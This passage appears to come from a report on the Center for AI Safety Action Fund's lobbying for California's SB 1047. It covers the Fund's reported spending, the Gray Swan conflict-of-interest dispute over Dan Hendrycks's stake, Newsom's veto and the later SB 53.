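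The Action Fund reported that no independent contractor had received more than $100,000. If that is correct, it split its lobbying fees among at least six firms or individuals. That is a lot for an organisation of four people, so the entry may be a mistake.

The return does not divide the spending between Sacramento and Washington. California requires organisations that employ lobbyists to file reports with the state. The Action Fund may have filed one, but none has come to light. Without such a report, it would be wrong to treat the whole $501,237, let alone the whole $2.4 million, as the cost of the SB 1047 campaign.

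The Action Fund ended the year with $1,762,122 in net assets, three times what it had at the start, even though the bill faced strong opposition. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, and Pluribus News cited a tally in a Senate analysis in which opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one. The Action Fund may have received some of its money too late to spend, or kept a reserve for 2025.

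### The Gray Swan dispute

One objection to the Action Fund's role concerned Hendrycks's business interests. On 16 July 2024, Gray Swan, an AI security company he had co-founded, launched publicly after working in secret. Three days later, Pirate Wires argued that he could profit from a law his organisation had helped to write. By then SB 1047 required annual outside audits of the largest models, and Gray Swan sold tools for testing and securing AI systems. Pirate Wires also warned that the company could gain power over the industry if its tests became the accepted standard of safety.

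Hendrycks replied on X that the bill's audits resembled those of an accounting firm such as PwC. An auditor would check whether a developer had done what it promised, not whether its safety tests were good enough. He said Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits. Pirate Wires answered that auditors would need evidence, and that developers might buy Gray Swan's tools to produce it.

This answer is somewhat persuasive, because a law that requires testing helps companies that sell tests, whoever conducts the audit. But the bill covered only a few very large developers, some of which could build their own tools, so the potential gain was limited. The version then before the legislature also delayed the first audits until 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047*. The August amendments brought them forward to 2026.

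On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) said it took no position on the bill and would not become a compliance auditor. It announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. Goldman later reported that Hendrycks had made the same promise on X. Astral Codex Ten valued the stake at about $20 million, although any valuation of such a young private company is uncertain.

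Giving up the stake was a serious response and removed the main financial motive, but it did not resolve the question of disclosure. Hendrycks had testified for the bill before a legislative committee on 2 July, two weeks before Gray Swan's launch, and it is not clear whether he had told legislators about the company. The Action Fund's policy required officers to disclose conflicts of interest, but its board had only two voting members in 2024, so it was poorly placed to scrutinise its own president. None of this shows that he shaped the bill to benefit Gray Swan, and he had publicly expressed concern about AI risk before the company launched.

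### The veto and SB 53

The Senate passed SB 1047 on 21 May 2024, by 32 votes to 1 according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The Assembly passed it on 28 August, and the Senate gave final approval the next day by 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He then convened an expert group, and in 2025 he signed Senator Scott Wiener's narrower SB 53, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, classes as a transparency law. Wiener presented it as turning the companies' voluntary safety commitments into legal duties. Before it passed, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million.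 The Action Fund did not sponsor SB 53. The Assembly committee listed its sponsors as Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project.
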